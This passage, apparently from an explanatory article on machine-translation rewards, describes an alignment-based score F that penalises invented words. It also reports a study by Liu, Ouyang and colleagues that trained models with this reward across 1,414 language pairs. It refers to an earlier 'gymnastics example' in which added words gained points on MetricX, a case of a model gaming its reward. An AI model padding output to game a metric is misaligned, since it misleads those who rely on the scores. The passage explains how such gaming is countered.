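where $F$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. A second network finds the pairs of words that match in meaning. $F$ then combines the share of translated words with a partner in the source and the share of source words with a partner in the translation. Their program also removes passages in a different language before it computes $F$, because words copied from the source would otherwise match perfectly.

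Suppose a translation has 20 words that match all 20 source words, plus ten invented words. The invented words lower the share of matching words from 1 to 0.67 and $F$ from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 4 points. The additions in the gymnastics example gained only 0.86 points on MetricX, so they would no longer produce a net gain.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues trained three language models with this reward on text without human translations, keeping a small divergence penalty. They report that their best model outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, by a large margin across 1,414 language pairs. Their evaluation used MetricX again, but added a version of BLEU and a separate language model as judge. Translations in the wrong language received the lowest possible score from the neural judges.
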